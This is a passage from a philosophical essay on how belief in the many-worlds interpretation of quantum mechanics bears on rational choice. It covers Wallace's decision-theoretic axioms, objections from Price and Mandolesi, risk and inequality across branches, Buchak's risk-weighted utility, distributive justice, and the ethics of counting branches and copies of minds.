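An example from Wallace shows how strong the state supervenience axiom is. He has one square of chocolate left and two friends, Alice and Bob. If he had to choose, he would give it to Alice, but he would rather toss a coin. This is consistent with ordinary decision theory if he describes the outcomes more fully, since "Alice gets it after a fair toss" differs from "Alice gets it because I favoured her". That works as long as the final state contains some trace of the toss, but the theorem applies state supervenience just after an erasure, when the traces are gone. The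 axiom therefore rules out caring whether the toss was fair even if nobody could ever find out, a preference that many people would not call irrational. Mandolesi cites a 2016 paper by L. Jansson that argues against state supervenience.

The erasures may also be impossible. Branches stay separate because records of their differences spread irretrievably into the environment, but the proof needs two branches with different histories to end in exactly the same state. Mandolesi thinks that Wallace relies on conflicting claims. Wallace had suggested a way round the problem in his 2005 paper. The agent doesn't know or care exactly how the records disperse, so it should be indifferent between the actual dispersal and an imaginary one that leaves the two bets in the same state. Decision theorists often consider choices that nobody will ever face, so the impossibility of perfect erasure probably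 doesn't defeat the proof, but it does make the proof depend on the agent's attitude to an idealised act.

### Preferences about all the branches together

In *Decisions, Decisions*, the philosopher Huw Price (2008) argues that many worlds gives agents something new to have preferences about, the whole collection of real outcomes, and that an agent can care about anything that exists ("Where goes ontology, there a possible preference"). This objection doesn't require him to find fault with any particular step of the argument.

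Suppose an agent ranks whole quantum states by how things go in their worst branch. It knows what each act will produce, so it isn't handling uncertainty badly. Maximising a branch-weighted sum is also a way of ranking whole quantum states, and the agent already has a different one. Price says Deutsch and Wallace rule out such agents only by assuming that utility belongs to what happens inside a branch.

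Price tries to show that preferences of this kind can be sensible. In his example, a shark bites off a swimmer's right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to grow a mirror-image copy of the left leg and attach it, and the swimmer agrees because the risks are small. It then turns out that the clinic will copy the swimmer's whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave the copy to wake up legless in another ward. Price finds this much worse than running a small risk, and he would feel no better on hearing that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight.

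The case also bears on the argument that weights need no more justification than chances do. Price says that if there is only one world, we have a good reason to give little attention to an unlikely victim, because we are confident that the victim will never exist. Under many worlds the victim certainly exists, so we need a different reason.

Greaves has suggested that choices about quantum branching differ from ordinary questions of fairness because all the people affected are the agent's own future selves. Price replies that decision theory never required the agent to be the beneficiary. Someone choosing what will happen to a group of children might learn that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could still rationally weigh the interests of the whole group as he did before.

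Price would also reject the rule that an option is better if it is worse for nobody and better for some. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would think the second option is worse because it is unfair. An agent with the same attitude to its successors would violate diachronic consistency, an axiom that Wallace defends separately.

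He argues that it prevents conflict between an agent and its successors. People can cope with isolated conflicts of this kind, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. But an agent that branches constantly could not carry out any plan if its successors always wanted to undo it. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a person who would rather be a physicist than a musician, but who would like some successors to be physicists and others musicians. Wallace replies that a successor who forgot the reason for becoming a musician would switch to physics. He grants that this doesn't cover some cases, such as a choice between two civilisations to found on a new planet, but considers them too contrived to affect everyday decisions.

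Mandolesi shows that the axiom does more than prevent conflict over time. It also tells the agent to ignore what happens in other branches when it decides what should happen in this one. He calls this branch independence, and it is the many-worlds counterpart of the independence axiom. In his example, the electron has equal weights and there are three bets:

- Bet A pays $1,000 on "up" and costs $100 on "down".
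- Bet B pays $1,000 on "up" and nothing on "down".
- Bet C is bet B, followed by bet A in the "down" branches only.

The axiom requires an agent that prefers A to not betting to prefer C to B. A weight-linear agent whose utility equals its money does prefer C, because it values B at $500 and C, which leads to $1,000 with weight 3/4 and a loss of $100 with weight 1/4, at $725. But another agent might want some branches in which it has $1,000 and place little value on more such branches. It might accept A on its own and still prefer B to C, because B already provides the $1,000 branches and C adds a loss.

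This agent need not be in conflict with its successors. The successor who sees "down" in bet B can remember that another branch contains the $1,000, still care about it, and refuse bet A as the original agent wanted. Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency therefore doesn't rule this agent out. The assumption Price objects to, that the value of a reward depends only on the branch it is in, does rule it out. The drawback of the agent's attitude is that its successors must keep caring about branches they will never see again and remember enough about them to know what to do.

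Some of Price's own suggestions are harder to follow in practice. On one view he describes, every outcome that occurs matters to the agent in the same way, whatever its weight. This view compares outcomes and doesn't count branches, so it is no objection that the number of branches is vague. But Mandolesi points out that quantum states spread, so almost any act leaves at least a minute weight on almost any outcome. He imagines a bet that pays $1,000 if an electron is "up" and costs $1,000,000 if it is "down". An electron prepared perfectly as "up" would have no "down" branch, but no real preparation is perfect. An agent that ignored weights would have to treat the loss as seriously as the gain, and might find all its options equally good, since each leads to almost every outcome.

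Mandolesi uses this example against solution continuity, which he thinks nobody should assume before proving that tiny weights don't matter. The example is at least as awkward for agents that disregard weight. An agent that wants to be able to choose has a practical reason to let heavier branches count for more. That reason doesn't require an outcome's value to rise in exact proportion to its weight. An agent could give extra attention to its worst branches while still ignoring those of negligible weight.

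### A branch-sensitive agent that satisfies the axioms

The branch-sensitive agent described earlier that takes the square root of the weighted total of good lives is compatible with every axiom in the table. It prefers a quantum coin toss for 2.2 million lives to a guaranteed one million only if it believes in many worlds.

If many worlds is true and the agent knows the quantum state, taking the square root never changes the order of its options, since a larger total has a larger square root. The agent therefore ranks quantum bets exactly as a weight-linear agent would if its utility were the number of lives in a branch. It is indifferent to splitting and to how a state arises, and its successors agree with its plans, so the theorem does not rule it out.

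The agent's unusual attitude appears when it is uncertain about something that is the same in every branch. Suppose the 2.2 million lives depend on an unknown digit of pi instead of a quantum coin. The agent values this gamble as it would value the coin toss under collapse, so it ranks the quantum coin first, the certain million second and the gamble on pi last. Wallace's axioms concern an agent that knows the quantum state, and they don't connect its attitude to branches with its attitude to ordinary ignorance. By the theorem, an agent that accepts the axioms ranks quantum bets by a weighted sum of some utility function, but this function may differ from the one it would have used if it believed in collapse. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the agent will choose differently when it changes its mind about physics.

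Mandolesi's most general objection is that the theorem may be circular as an explanation of quantum probability. Physicists who use decoherence to identify branches routinely discard parts of the quantum state with tiny weights, usually on the grounds that those parts are improbable. If they can't do this before proving the Born rule, the theory may not contain orderly branches with agents and bets in them. This is a serious problem for deriving probability from a bare quantum state, but it matters much less to an agent that already accepts quantum mechanics, branches and weights, and wants to know what to do.

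Whether the theorem should persuade that agent depends on the agent's values. If it cares only about what happens within each branch, and doesn't mind extra splitting or how a state came about, the theorem gives it a good argument for ranking quantum bets by branch weight. If it cares how its branches compare with one another, it rejects one of the premises, and the proof gives it no independent reason to stop caring about that.

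## Caring about risk and equality across branches

Some agents respect branch weights but are still branch-sensitive. Coming to believe in many worlds can change whether such an agent takes a particular risk, in either direction.

### Diminishing returns over all branches together

Belief in many worlds makes the agent whose utility is the square root of the weighted total of good lives more willing to gamble. Act A guarantees a million lives, and the agent values it at 1. Act B is a quantum coin toss for 2.2 million lives or none, which the agent values at 0.742 if it believes in a single world and 1.049 if it believes in many. When it is unsure about the physics, it averages these two values, weighted by its confidence in each view, so it switches to B once its confidence in many worlds passes about 84%.

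An observer could detect this attitude by offering the agent a guaranteed number of lives in place of the gamble. If an unknown digit of pi decides act B, the agent will accept any offer above 0.55 million, because √0.55 is 0.742. If a quantum coin decides it and the agent believes in many worlds, it will accept only offers above 1.1 million. It would even accept a prize of 1.1 million lives instead of 2.2 million to have a quantum coin decide rather than the digit.

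A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, proposes using quantum coins in this way for large decisions. One commenter imagines someone who can't tell whether investing in AI research would help or harm. One of the two options, investing or abstaining, has a 98% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other is safe, but each is equally likely to be the dangerous one. Choosing with an ordinary coin, assumed to land the same way in every branch, gives a 49% chance of catastrophe. A quantum coin gives the same chance but guarantees that branches with half the total weight take the safe option. Suppose the 98% is also a branch weight. An agent whose utility is the square root of the surviving weight then gets an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × √0.02, or 0.571, from the ordinary coin and √0.51, or 0.714, from the quantum one.

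The commenter points out that the quantum coin also makes it nearly certain that a large part of the future ends in catastrophe. If it is good in itself that some branches survive, it may be equally bad in itself that some don't. An agent might, for example, add the square root of the surviving branches' weight and subtract the square root of the doomed branches' weight. If a digit of pi decides everyone's survival, this agent gets +1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages to 0. A fair quantum coin gives it √½ − √½, which is also 0. Diminishing returns favour the quantum coin only if they apply more to the good outcomes than to the bad ones.

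Another objection in the same discussion is that most of what people call chance is already quantum. The random motion of air molecules affects a coin on a long throw, and molecular noise affects which genes end up in each egg or sperm cell. Over decades, such events spread many outcomes across branches even if nobody uses a quantum coin. The objector grants that some facts are the same in every branch, such as whether a particular million-digit binary number from the expansion of pi is a product of exactly two primes. A quantum coin can still make a difference when an outcome depends on such a fact, for instance by choosing whether the fate of humanity will depend on a number from pi or on one from e.

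The programmer Hal Finney thought that many worlds should move risk-averse altruists towards maximising the expected amount of good. In *Morality and Many Worlds*, Finney (2002) had described a person's task as shifting the measure of the branches towards the welfare of whatever matters most to them. His remark about risk is correct for an agent who takes the square root of the total lives across all branches, as long as the risk is quantum, because each option then produces a known total and a larger total is always better. It is wrong for an altruist who takes the square root of the lives within each branch, because that altruist refuses act B whether or not many worlds is true.

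The same distinction matters in a forum dispute about bounded utility functions, which never rise above a fixed ceiling. People adopt them partly to stop tiny probabilities of enormous rewards from controlling their choices. One participant refused to trade a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ flourishing people for a 10% chance of 10¹⁰². The other was inclined to accept, and added that if the gamble is quantum, an agent only has to prefer more good to less to take it. The first replied that people are also uncertain about things other than quantum events.

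Both points are right for an agent that applies a bounded function to the weighted total. Let L be the number of lives and let utility be L/(L + 10¹⁰⁰), which never reaches 1. The safe option has a utility of 0.5. If the gamble depends on shared uncertainty, its expected utility is 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.1, and the agent refuses. If it depends on a quantum event and many worlds is true, the weighted total is certain to be 10¹⁰¹ lives, which has a utility of about 0.91, and the agent accepts. The bound doesn't prevent the agent from accepting even a quantum gamble whose prize exists only in branches with one trillionth of the total weight, if the prize is more than a trillion times as large as the safe option.

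The second participant also wondered whether extra good lives would matter much if similar lives already exist in so many branches. That depends on which branches the agent counts. Suppose it includes branches that separated from its own long ago, so that the future it can influence has only 1% of the total weight, and the rest contains a weighted average of 1 million lives. Act A then brings the weighted total to 1 million. If a digit of pi decides the outcome of act B, the total is either 1.012 million or 0.99 million, and the average of the two square roots (with totals in millions) is about 1.0005. The agent now takes this gamble too, and the sure number of lives it would demand to give it up rises from 0.55 million to 1.097 million. The agent can change the large total only slightly, and the square root function is almost a straight line over such a small range. Belief in many worlds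 therefore makes this agent nearly indifferent to all risk, including risks unrelated to quantum mechanics.

### Disliking inequality between branches

An agent might want as many good lives as possible but dislike differences between branches. Suppose it values a future at the weighted mean number of lives minus 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how far branches typically lie from the mean. Act B has a mean of 1.1 million, and both of its outcomes are 1.1 million away from that mean, so its value is 1.1 − 0.22 = 0.88 million. Act A has a value of 1 million, so the agent chooses A if it believes in many worlds. If it believes in collapse, it expects no other branches, so it values B at 1.1 million and chooses B. Any penalty above one eleventh of a standard deviation would make the agent's choice depend on its belief in the same way.

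The table gives the guaranteed number of lives, in millions, that each of several agents would find exactly as good as act B if they believed in many worlds.

| What the agent maximises | A quantum coin decides | A digit of pi decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of lives | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average of the square root of lives in each branch | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Square root of the weighted total of lives | 1.1 | 0.55 |
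| Weighted mean minus 0.2 standard deviations | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Only the last two agents care which device decides, and they have opposite preferences. The agent that dislikes inequality would give something up to replace a quantum coin with a digit of pi, so that the result would be the same in every branch.

Subtracting a standard deviation can awkwardly lead an agent to refuse a free lottery that makes no branch worse. Suppose every branch has 1 million good lives, and a quantum lottery would add another million in branches with 1% of the weight. The mean would rise to 1.01 million and the standard deviation to about 0.1 million, so the value would fall to 0.99 million and the agent would refuse. *Inequality Penalty*, a LessWrong post about Carroll's views, describes this kind of attitude. If creating inequality at random is bad even when nobody loses, then it is wrong to give someone a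 present only if a coin lands heads, because the version of them who sees tails gets nothing. The post calls the consequences "potentially paralyzing".

In the comments on the LessWrong post *inequality penalty morality in many worlds*, one reader asked why anyone should care about inequality between people who can never observe each other. Inequality within a society can cause envy, and a transfer from rich to poor usually does more good than the rich person loses. Neither reason applies between branches, because people in different branches can't observe each other or transfer resources. The post's writer replied that some people care about inequality for its own sake and think that people they will never meet are as real as their neighbours. Such people have no obvious reason to care only about inequality within their own branch. But if someone values equality only for its effects, belief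 in many worlds gives them no new reason to avoid quantum gambles.

### One hundred futures

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice allows extra concern for bad outcomes without the standard deviation's awkward consequence. She explained it to Carroll in an interview transcribed on his website, Preposterous Universe. In one of her examples, two people would each rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between no cups and two. One has no use for a second cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but gives more weight to the worse outcome. Because they make the same choice, expected utility theory has to assign them the same utility function, but Buchak wants a theory that distinguishes their reasons.

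Buchak also mentions that most people refuse a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110. A concave utility function can explain the refusal, but someone with such a function who would refuse the flip however rich they were would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Few people are that cautious, so she concludes that something other than the declining value of each extra dollar must explain many refusals.

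In her theory, an agent has a utility function and a risk function r. To evaluate a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the worse outcome of a fair coin flip gets a weight of three quarters and the better outcome one quarter. For someone whose utility equals their money, the flip that loses $100 or wins $110 is then worth −75 + 27.5 = −$47.50. She also permits risk functions that give more weight to better outcomes.

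Buchak suggested that Carroll picture the possibilities as a hundred future Seans. He could give each of them $1 million, or give 98 of them $1 million, one of them nothing and one of them $20 million. If utility equals money, the second option has an expected utility of 1.18 against 1 for the first. With r(p) = p², its value in millions is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.01² × 19 = 0.982

so the agent prefers the equal payment. The unlucky Sean counts for about 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the luckiest for only 0.0001.

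Buchak held that Carroll was free to choose how much importance to give each possible Sean, because "only one of them will be actual". A possible Sean who gets nothing will then most likely never exist, and no real person will have gone without so that another could have $20 million. How cautious to be is therefore a matter of how one person pursues his own ends. Carroll noticed during the conversation that he couldn't say this as a believer in many worlds, because if a quantum device makes the selection, all of these Seans will be real. Buchak agreed that he would then face a problem of distributive justice, and that if he thought the worst-off people in a society deserved extra consideration, perhaps he should be averse to quantum risks as well.

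Buchak compares two ways of judging a society without knowing who one will be in it. John Harsanyi proposed maximising expected utility with an equal chance of being anyone, so he would see no difference between giving everyone $50 and giving half the people $100 and the rest nothing. John Rawls proposed looking only at the worst-off person, and would choose $50 for everyone. Buchak takes a position between them. She thinks we should be as risk-averse as is reasonable when deciding for other people, and should give the same degree of extra concern to the worst off in a society.

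When applied to branches, Harsanyi's rule is weight-linear, while Rawls's is unworkable because almost any act leaves something terrible in a branch of tiny weight. Buchak's rule avoids that problem. With r(p) = p², no group of branches counts for more than twice its weight, so a one-in-a-billion disaster counts for about two in a billion. Her rule also accepts free improvements. For example, the lottery that adds a million lives in 1% of the future raises the value from 1 to 1 + 0.01² × 1 = 1.0001.

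With this formula, believing in many worlds changes an agent's choice only if the agent has one risk function for chances and another for distributions among real people. An agent that uses r(p) = p² for both refuses the unequal payment whether the hundred Seans are real or merely possible. Someone who judges ordinary risks by their expected value but follows Buchak's rule in matters of justice would accept the unequal payment under collapse and refuse it under many worlds.

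Buchak suggested that Carroll could avoid this because all the Seans are him, and a person may be allowed to treat his own future selves in ways he could not treat strangers. Carroll rejected the suggestion at the time because he thinks his successors become separate people once they exist, but he later returned to his old position. *Inequality Penalty* quotes a question-and-answer session in which a listener suggested that the successors differ from strangers because they all remember making the choice. Carroll answered that many worlds is "just a distraction" and that the analysis is the same for a hundred real successors as for hypothetical ones. He said that none of them has a right to complain, since he makes the decision himself.

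Carroll's answer is plausible when a person gambles with their own future, because the Sean who gets nothing remembers accepting the terms, as any disappointed gambler does. But consent can't justify a choice in cases like act A and act B, where one person chooses for others who haven't agreed to anything. It also doesn't show that an agent must be indifferent to inequality among its successors, since a person can have the right to create an unlucky successor and still prefer not to.

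### Sharing a dose that cannot be divided

In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe (2023) argue that believers in many worlds should choose differently from nonbelievers when people have unequal claims to something indivisible. Unlike Price, who objected to giving unlikely successors less consideration, they accept the standard weights and use the same utilities whether or not many worlds is true.

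They begin with a case that involves no quantum mechanics. Ann and Bill have a painful disease that lasts a year. Each week Ann suffers 6 units of pain and Bill 4, and there is one dose of a drug that will free one of them from pain for that week. Giving Ann every dose relieves 52 × 6 = 312 units. Giving her 60% of the doses and Bill 40% relieves only 270.4, but most people would think it fairer. If the fairness is worth 100 units, sharing is better by 58.4 units.

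Now suppose the disease lasts one week and there is a single dose. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 5.2 units on average. Some philosophers would still hold the lottery, but Papineau and Rowe say that if only one outcome occurs, nothing makes up for the lost 0.8 units. In their view, Bill wants relief from pain, and a chance of relief does him no good if he loses the lottery.

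If many worlds is true and the lottery is quantum, Ann's successor gets the drug in a branch of weight 0.6 and Bill's successor gets it in a branch of weight 0.4. Papineau and Rowe conclude that the lottery really shares the relief, as the weekly doses did. If fairness is worth as much per week as in the year-long case, it adds about 1.9 units, and the lottery scores 7.1 against 6. They accept that the gain in fairness won't always exceed the loss of relief. A lottery decided by a digit of pi would not have this advantage, because the same person would get the drug in every branch.

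The comparison with the year-long case is the weakest part of the argument. Over the year, Bill has weeks without pain to make up for the bad ones. In the quantum lottery, the Bill who loses has a week of pain and nothing to make up for it, because the relief goes to someone he will never meet. If each successor is a separate person with a separate claim, then Ann's claim is stronger than Bill's in both branches, and the lottery wrongly gives Bill the drug in one of them. Papineau and Rowe's argument requires the claim to belong to the pre-lottery Bill, whose future includes both successors. Someone who thinks, as Greaves does, that a person has reason to care about all their successors could accept this. Carroll's view that the successors are separate people makes it harder to accept.

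In the published reviews of Papineau and Rowe's paper, a referee raised the related question of whether Ann and Bill were two people before the branching or two successors of one person. If they were successors of one person, helping both would be ordinary fairness between two real people in pain, and there would be nothing unorthodox about it. Papineau and Rowe revised the paper to make clear that both people exist beforehand and that each has successors in both branches. The referee also noted that everything physically possible happens somewhere, so both get the drug in some branches and neither does in others. These branches have so little weight that they hardly affect the totals.

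The philosopher John Broome rejects the other assumption, that lotteries have no such value in a single world. According to *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby, 2014), he thinks that entering a claim in a lottery gives it a kind of surrogate satisfaction, which can outweigh a loss of fairness in the outcome. Lazenby replies that any fairness a lottery adds, however great, should count only after fairness in the outcome. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025) uses Broome's account to defend using lotteries rather than fixed cut-offs to turn an algorithm's predictions into decisions, and answers the objection that lotteries are only for breaking ties between equal claims. If Broome and Vredenburgh are right, a believer in collapse may already have good reason to hold a lottery for the dose. Many worlds could then strengthen the case for the lottery, but need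 not change the decision.

The two theories also differ over what a doctor should do after Bill wins a lottery for the drug. If only one outcome occurs, Papineau and Rowe think the doctor should help Ann, who is in more pain. Under many worlds, a doctor who did so would give Ann the drug in both branches, and the lottery would achieve nothing. To give Bill the drug as planned, the doctor has to keep caring about the other branch, which nobody in the room can observe.

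### Averaging over copies

Another way to use weights is to ask what proportion of one's copies are doing well. A reply to mako yass's question on LessWrong applies this to cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Suppose someone cares above all about not being tortured and thinks there is a tiny chance that a cruel regime will revive them. If there is only one world, they shouldn't sign up. If many worlds is true, some of their copies will be tortured whether or not they sign up, for example in branches where the Nazis won the war. The reply argues that they should therefore try to lower the percentage of their copies who are tortured, and that signing up would do so because most revived copies would be treated well.

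Suppose the other branches contain 100 units of this person's copies, measured by weight, and 10 of those units are tortured. Signing up adds 1 unit of revived copies, of which 0.01 is tortured. The proportion tortured falls from 10% to 10.01/101, or about 9.9%, even though the amount of torture rises and none of the copies who were already suffering is any better off. Adding 100 units with a torture rate of 5% would lower the proportion further, to 7.5%, while another 5 units were tortured. This gives a person who wants to prevent torture a strong reason not to average in this way. Averaging would also make the choice depend on how common torture is in branches that nobody can inspect. If the rate there were below 1%, signing up would raise the proportion, so averaging would favor not signing up.

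In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky says he wants the largest possible proportion of his future selves to be happy and doesn't care about having more of them. This sounds similar but rarely has unusual consequences. If every option leaves him with successors of the same total weight, the happy proportion is the weight of the happy branches divided by a constant, and he chooses as a weight-linear agent would. The cryonics case is different because signing up increases the weight of the copies he averages over, and because the average includes branches that separated from his long ago.

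Yudkowsky extends the idea to other people, in line with his sympathy for average utilitarianism. He puts the welfare of existing people ahead of creating more, though he admits he is confused about the reasoning. A commenter named Carl objected that an altruist who wanted to improve these proportions would do best to neglect existing people. If a rare mind has one unhappy copy, adding one happy copy makes half of its copies happy, whereas a common mind with a thousand unhappy copies would need a thousand happy ones for the same improvement. Carl argued that the people around us are probably common, so a powerful civilisation with this goal would spend its resources creating happy copies of strange and rare minds.

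## Caring about the number of branches or about surviving in one

Most of the agents considered so far care more about heavy branches than light ones, even if they don't simply add up the weights. Other agents might ignore weight entirely. A person might think a happy life in a branch of tiny weight is still one more happy life, or might be content as long as a successor survives in some branch. Preferences like these lead to far stranger choices than a dislike of inequality between branches.

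### Ten billion visits to the spa

If every branch counts equally, later events matter more than earlier ones, because more people live through them. *Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates this with a simplified universe in which all worlds split at regular intervals. Suppose each world becomes ten worlds every day. Someone can book a five-hour session at a spa today or a two-hour session in ten days' time, for the same price. The session will have no lasting effects, and they will spend the other day at work. Going today is the common-sense choice. But in ten days this person will have 10¹⁰ successors, so the later booking provides 2 × 10¹⁰ hours, while the earlier one provides 5. An agent that adds up the hours over all branches should wait, even if the later session lasts only two microseconds.

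By the same reasoning, unpleasant things should happen as early as possible. A dentist offers a one-hour procedure today or a half-hour procedure in ten days, once new equipment arrives. Waiting would cause 5 billion hours of discomfort across all the branches, so the counting agent should have the procedure today, even if it took all day.

*Ethics in Many Worlds* sets aside what is in a person's own interest, since that depends on difficult issues about personal identity. The examples work best for an altruist, or for someone booking a treat for their partner. They also require an agent that cares about totals. An agent that cares about average welfare will go to the spa today. So will a weight-linear agent, because each of the 10¹⁰ successors has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the later session worth two hours to that agent.

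A counting agent may have trouble ever enjoying anything. On the tenth day, each successor can multiply the total enjoyment by ten by waiting one more day, and it will have the same reason to wait the day after. The agent will therefore postpone every pleasure until the final date, or indefinitely if there isn't one.

### Letting a small credence decide

*Ethics in Many Worlds* claims that an agent needn't be confident in many worlds for this reasoning to control its choices. Let c be the agent's credence in many worlds. Going to the spa today provides 5 hours on either view. Going later provides 2 hours if there is only one world and 2 × 10¹⁰ if there are many, so its expected total is

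(1 − c) × 2 + c × 2 × 10¹⁰

This exceeds 5 when c is above about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 7 billion. The post compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite reward for believing in God is supposed to outweigh any doubt that God exists. It adds that even for someone who gives only a little importance to total welfare, the multiplying branches might outweigh everything else they care about.

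The argument applies only to an agent that already values each branch as much as the whole world of a collapse theory. For a weight-linear agent, which values each branch in proportion to its weight, the stakes are the same on both views, because the weights sum to 1 under many worlds. Someone with several values must also decide how much total welfare counts relative to the rest. If they limit how much it can count, for example by using a bounded utility function, no number of branches can overwhelm their other values.

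An agent that accepts the argument also has to apply it to more extravagant theories. Suppose it gives a credence of one in a billion to a theory on which every world becomes a hundred worlds each day. That theory predicts 10²⁰ copies after ten days, so it adds 10¹¹ to the expected number of copies, ten times as many as the tenfold theory would if the agent were certain of it. The agent's plans will therefore depend on whichever theory adds the most to the expected number, and there may be no limit to how extravagant such theories can be. Most people who noticed this would rather stop caring about the number of branches than base their plans on their least plausible beliefs.

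### Whether there is a number to count

Real branching is much faster than in the example, which would make the effect larger. But on the decoherence account, the number of branches depends on how detailed the description is. *Ethics in Many Worlds* initially treats this as unimportant, arguing that people are also imprecisely defined and that the argument requires only that there are more minds later, not an exact number. A philosopher of physics whom its author consulted thought that the conclusion probably did depend on counting branches, and that ordinary decisions would probably be unaffected if branches have a measure whose total stays constant.

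The spa decision doesn't require an exact number of branches. Almost any useful description gives today's branch more than two and a half descendants in ten days, which is enough to favour waiting. The lack of an exact number becomes a problem when an agent compares acts that take place at the same time, such as a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. A coarse description might give the seaside more branches, while a finer one might give the mountains more. The difference could easily outweigh everything the agent knows about beaches and hotels, but the agent can't find out which holiday has more branches without first choosing a level of detail. Its utility function therefore has clear but bizarre implications for when to act, and no usable ones for most other choices.

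Counting branches wouldn't even support the extreme caution that Pearce recommends to drivers. As Vinding argues, caution harms people too, so a driver who ignored the measure of branches would have to compare two vast and indefinite numbers of victims.

A natural response is to use weights, since the combined weight of all the branches in which someone visits the spa is well defined for practical purposes. A borderline case of a spa visit changes that weight only slightly, whereas changing the level of detail used to count branches can multiply their number by a trillion. This difference is a reason to object to vagueness in the number of branches, even though "visits the spa" and "person" are vague too.

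The number of branches may be infinite. *Ethics in Many Worlds* mentions this as a further obstacle, because if there are infinitely many worlds both today and next week, it may be wrong to say that next week has more.

### People in light branches feel no less

The number of branches is vague, which is a reason not to count them, but this doesn't show that an agent should use weights instead. *Ethics in Many Worlds* considers the idea that value is diluted when a mind splits. On this view, if a mind splits into ten equal successors, each matters a tenth as much as the original, just as each branch contributes a tenth of the energy. The post objects that the value of an experience doesn't depend on how much matter produces it. For example, a computer simulation of a brain would not matter more if its components were made of lead.

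In the comments, the post's author adds Vaidman's observation that nobody can feel the weight of their own branch. If an experience matters because of what it is like, a headache in a light branch should be as bad as the same headache in a heavy one. Our branch also weighs far less now than it did yesterday, so dilution seems to imply that our welfare matters far less today than it did then.

A commenter replies that we should think of measure as a generalised count of experiences, not as a property of the experiences themselves. Two people having headaches is worse than one, even though neither headache hurts more because there are two. On this view, weight replaces the number of people in the calculation. The commenter also finds it odd to use weights when predicting one's own future but ignore them when thinking about other people.

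This reply deals with the comparison between today and yesterday, because yesterday's successors together have the same weight as yesterday's person. The low weight of our branch can't affect our choices either, because every future we can bring about descends from this branch, so its weight multiplies the value of every option by the same factor.

The commenter's view is still an assumption about value. Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a weight, but it doesn't imply that a person in a branch of half the weight is half as important. Someone who believes that every person matters equally can consistently refuse to discount people in low-weight branches. They then need to know how many such people there are, and the physics doesn't provide a number. The commenter warns that if they use some other measure of how much experience there is, they will have to explain why it should exclude far-fetched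 ways of finding minds in the quantum state, such as an elaborate scheme for interpreting the coffee in a mug as 10²³ different experiences.

Another objection to counting successors is that they existed all along. The minds that separate tomorrow might already exist today, overlapping like the threads in a rope before its end frays, so splitting wouldn't add any. *Ethics in Many Worlds* responds with the example of a conscious machine made of wires and relays. Someone could carefully split every component in two to make two working machines, then do the same to each of those. It seems absurd that the first machine contained all of these minds from the start.

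### Identical copies of a mind

The machine with split wires raises the question of whether a second, identical mind adds anything of value. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks this about simulated human lives. He supposes that a computer can run the whole life of a person called Alice in a rich, isolated environment, and that her life is good. The programmers could run the same life N times, either at once on different computers or in succession on one, or they could run the different lives of N people. Every copy of Alice has the same experiences, because any apparently random event in her world comes from the same stored list of numbers.

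Kent notes that copies would probably be cheaper, since the programmers need to scan only one brain. Suppose that scanning a brain costs 100 units and running each life costs 1. A budget of 1,010 would pay for ten different people or for 910 copies of Alice. An agent that values every copy as much as a new person would choose the copies, while one that thinks identical copies add nothing would choose the ten people.

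*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* examines a defence of the second choice. Any computer program could in principle run on falling dominoes. If dominoes were running a conscious mind and someone cut each one in half, the left halves and the right halves would both carry out the program. A person could also work through the program with pencil and paper, and could draw every line twice or use a thicker pencil. It is hard to believe that a thicker pencil creates more happiness. One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that an experience has no definite number of physical copies, so the number can't matter. The post calls this the Ignore-Copies view.

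Quantum amplitudes suggest an argument against this view. If an experimenter measures 100 electrons, each with an "up" branch of weight 2/3, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and each occurs in some branch. Only about 3% of the records contain 60 or more "ups", but those records have more than 90% of the weight. Real experimenters see the kinds of results that have most of the weight. Someone who counted each distinct record once would expect about 50 "ups" and would almost always be wrong. Amplitudes therefore seem to show that there can be more or less of an experience even when what it is like stays the same. If so, a second copy of a happy mind could mean more happiness, as a larger amplitude does.

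*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* develops the conflict with an example that involves no quantum mechanics. Twelve computers run the same conscious experience. In event A, eight of them receive a reward of £900, and in event B, six do. Those who ignore copies must value A and B equally, since each event leads to the same two experiences, one with the reward and one without. But Deutsch's argument about quantum bets seems to work for the computers too. By symmetry, event B is worth £450. In event A, the computers can be divided into three groups of four, two of which receive the reward, and the same steps give A a value of £600. Anyone who accepts this argument for branches but rejects it for computers needs to explain why.

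They would have to reject the step that divides the eight computers. In the post's version of the argument, the two groups of four play a further game in which one group wins a sum and the other loses the same sum. This game turns two distinct experiences into three, so it changes the situation for an agent that counts distinct experiences, even if none of the computers minds playing. Such an agent is therefore not indifferent to branching, which means it also rejects one of Wallace's axioms.

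The post finds a similar conflict with Carroll's argument about an observer who doesn't yet know which branch they are in. That argument depends on two identical observers asking which of them they are, a question that makes no sense on the Ignore-Copies view. The post concludes that someone might give up either many worlds or Ignore-Copies, in which case a physics experiment would have tested a theory about the ethics of copying. Or there might be a better explanation of the Born rule that refers only to distinct experiences. For example, the constant branching around an observer might produce more distinct experiences where there is more weight, though the post gives no reason to expect this.

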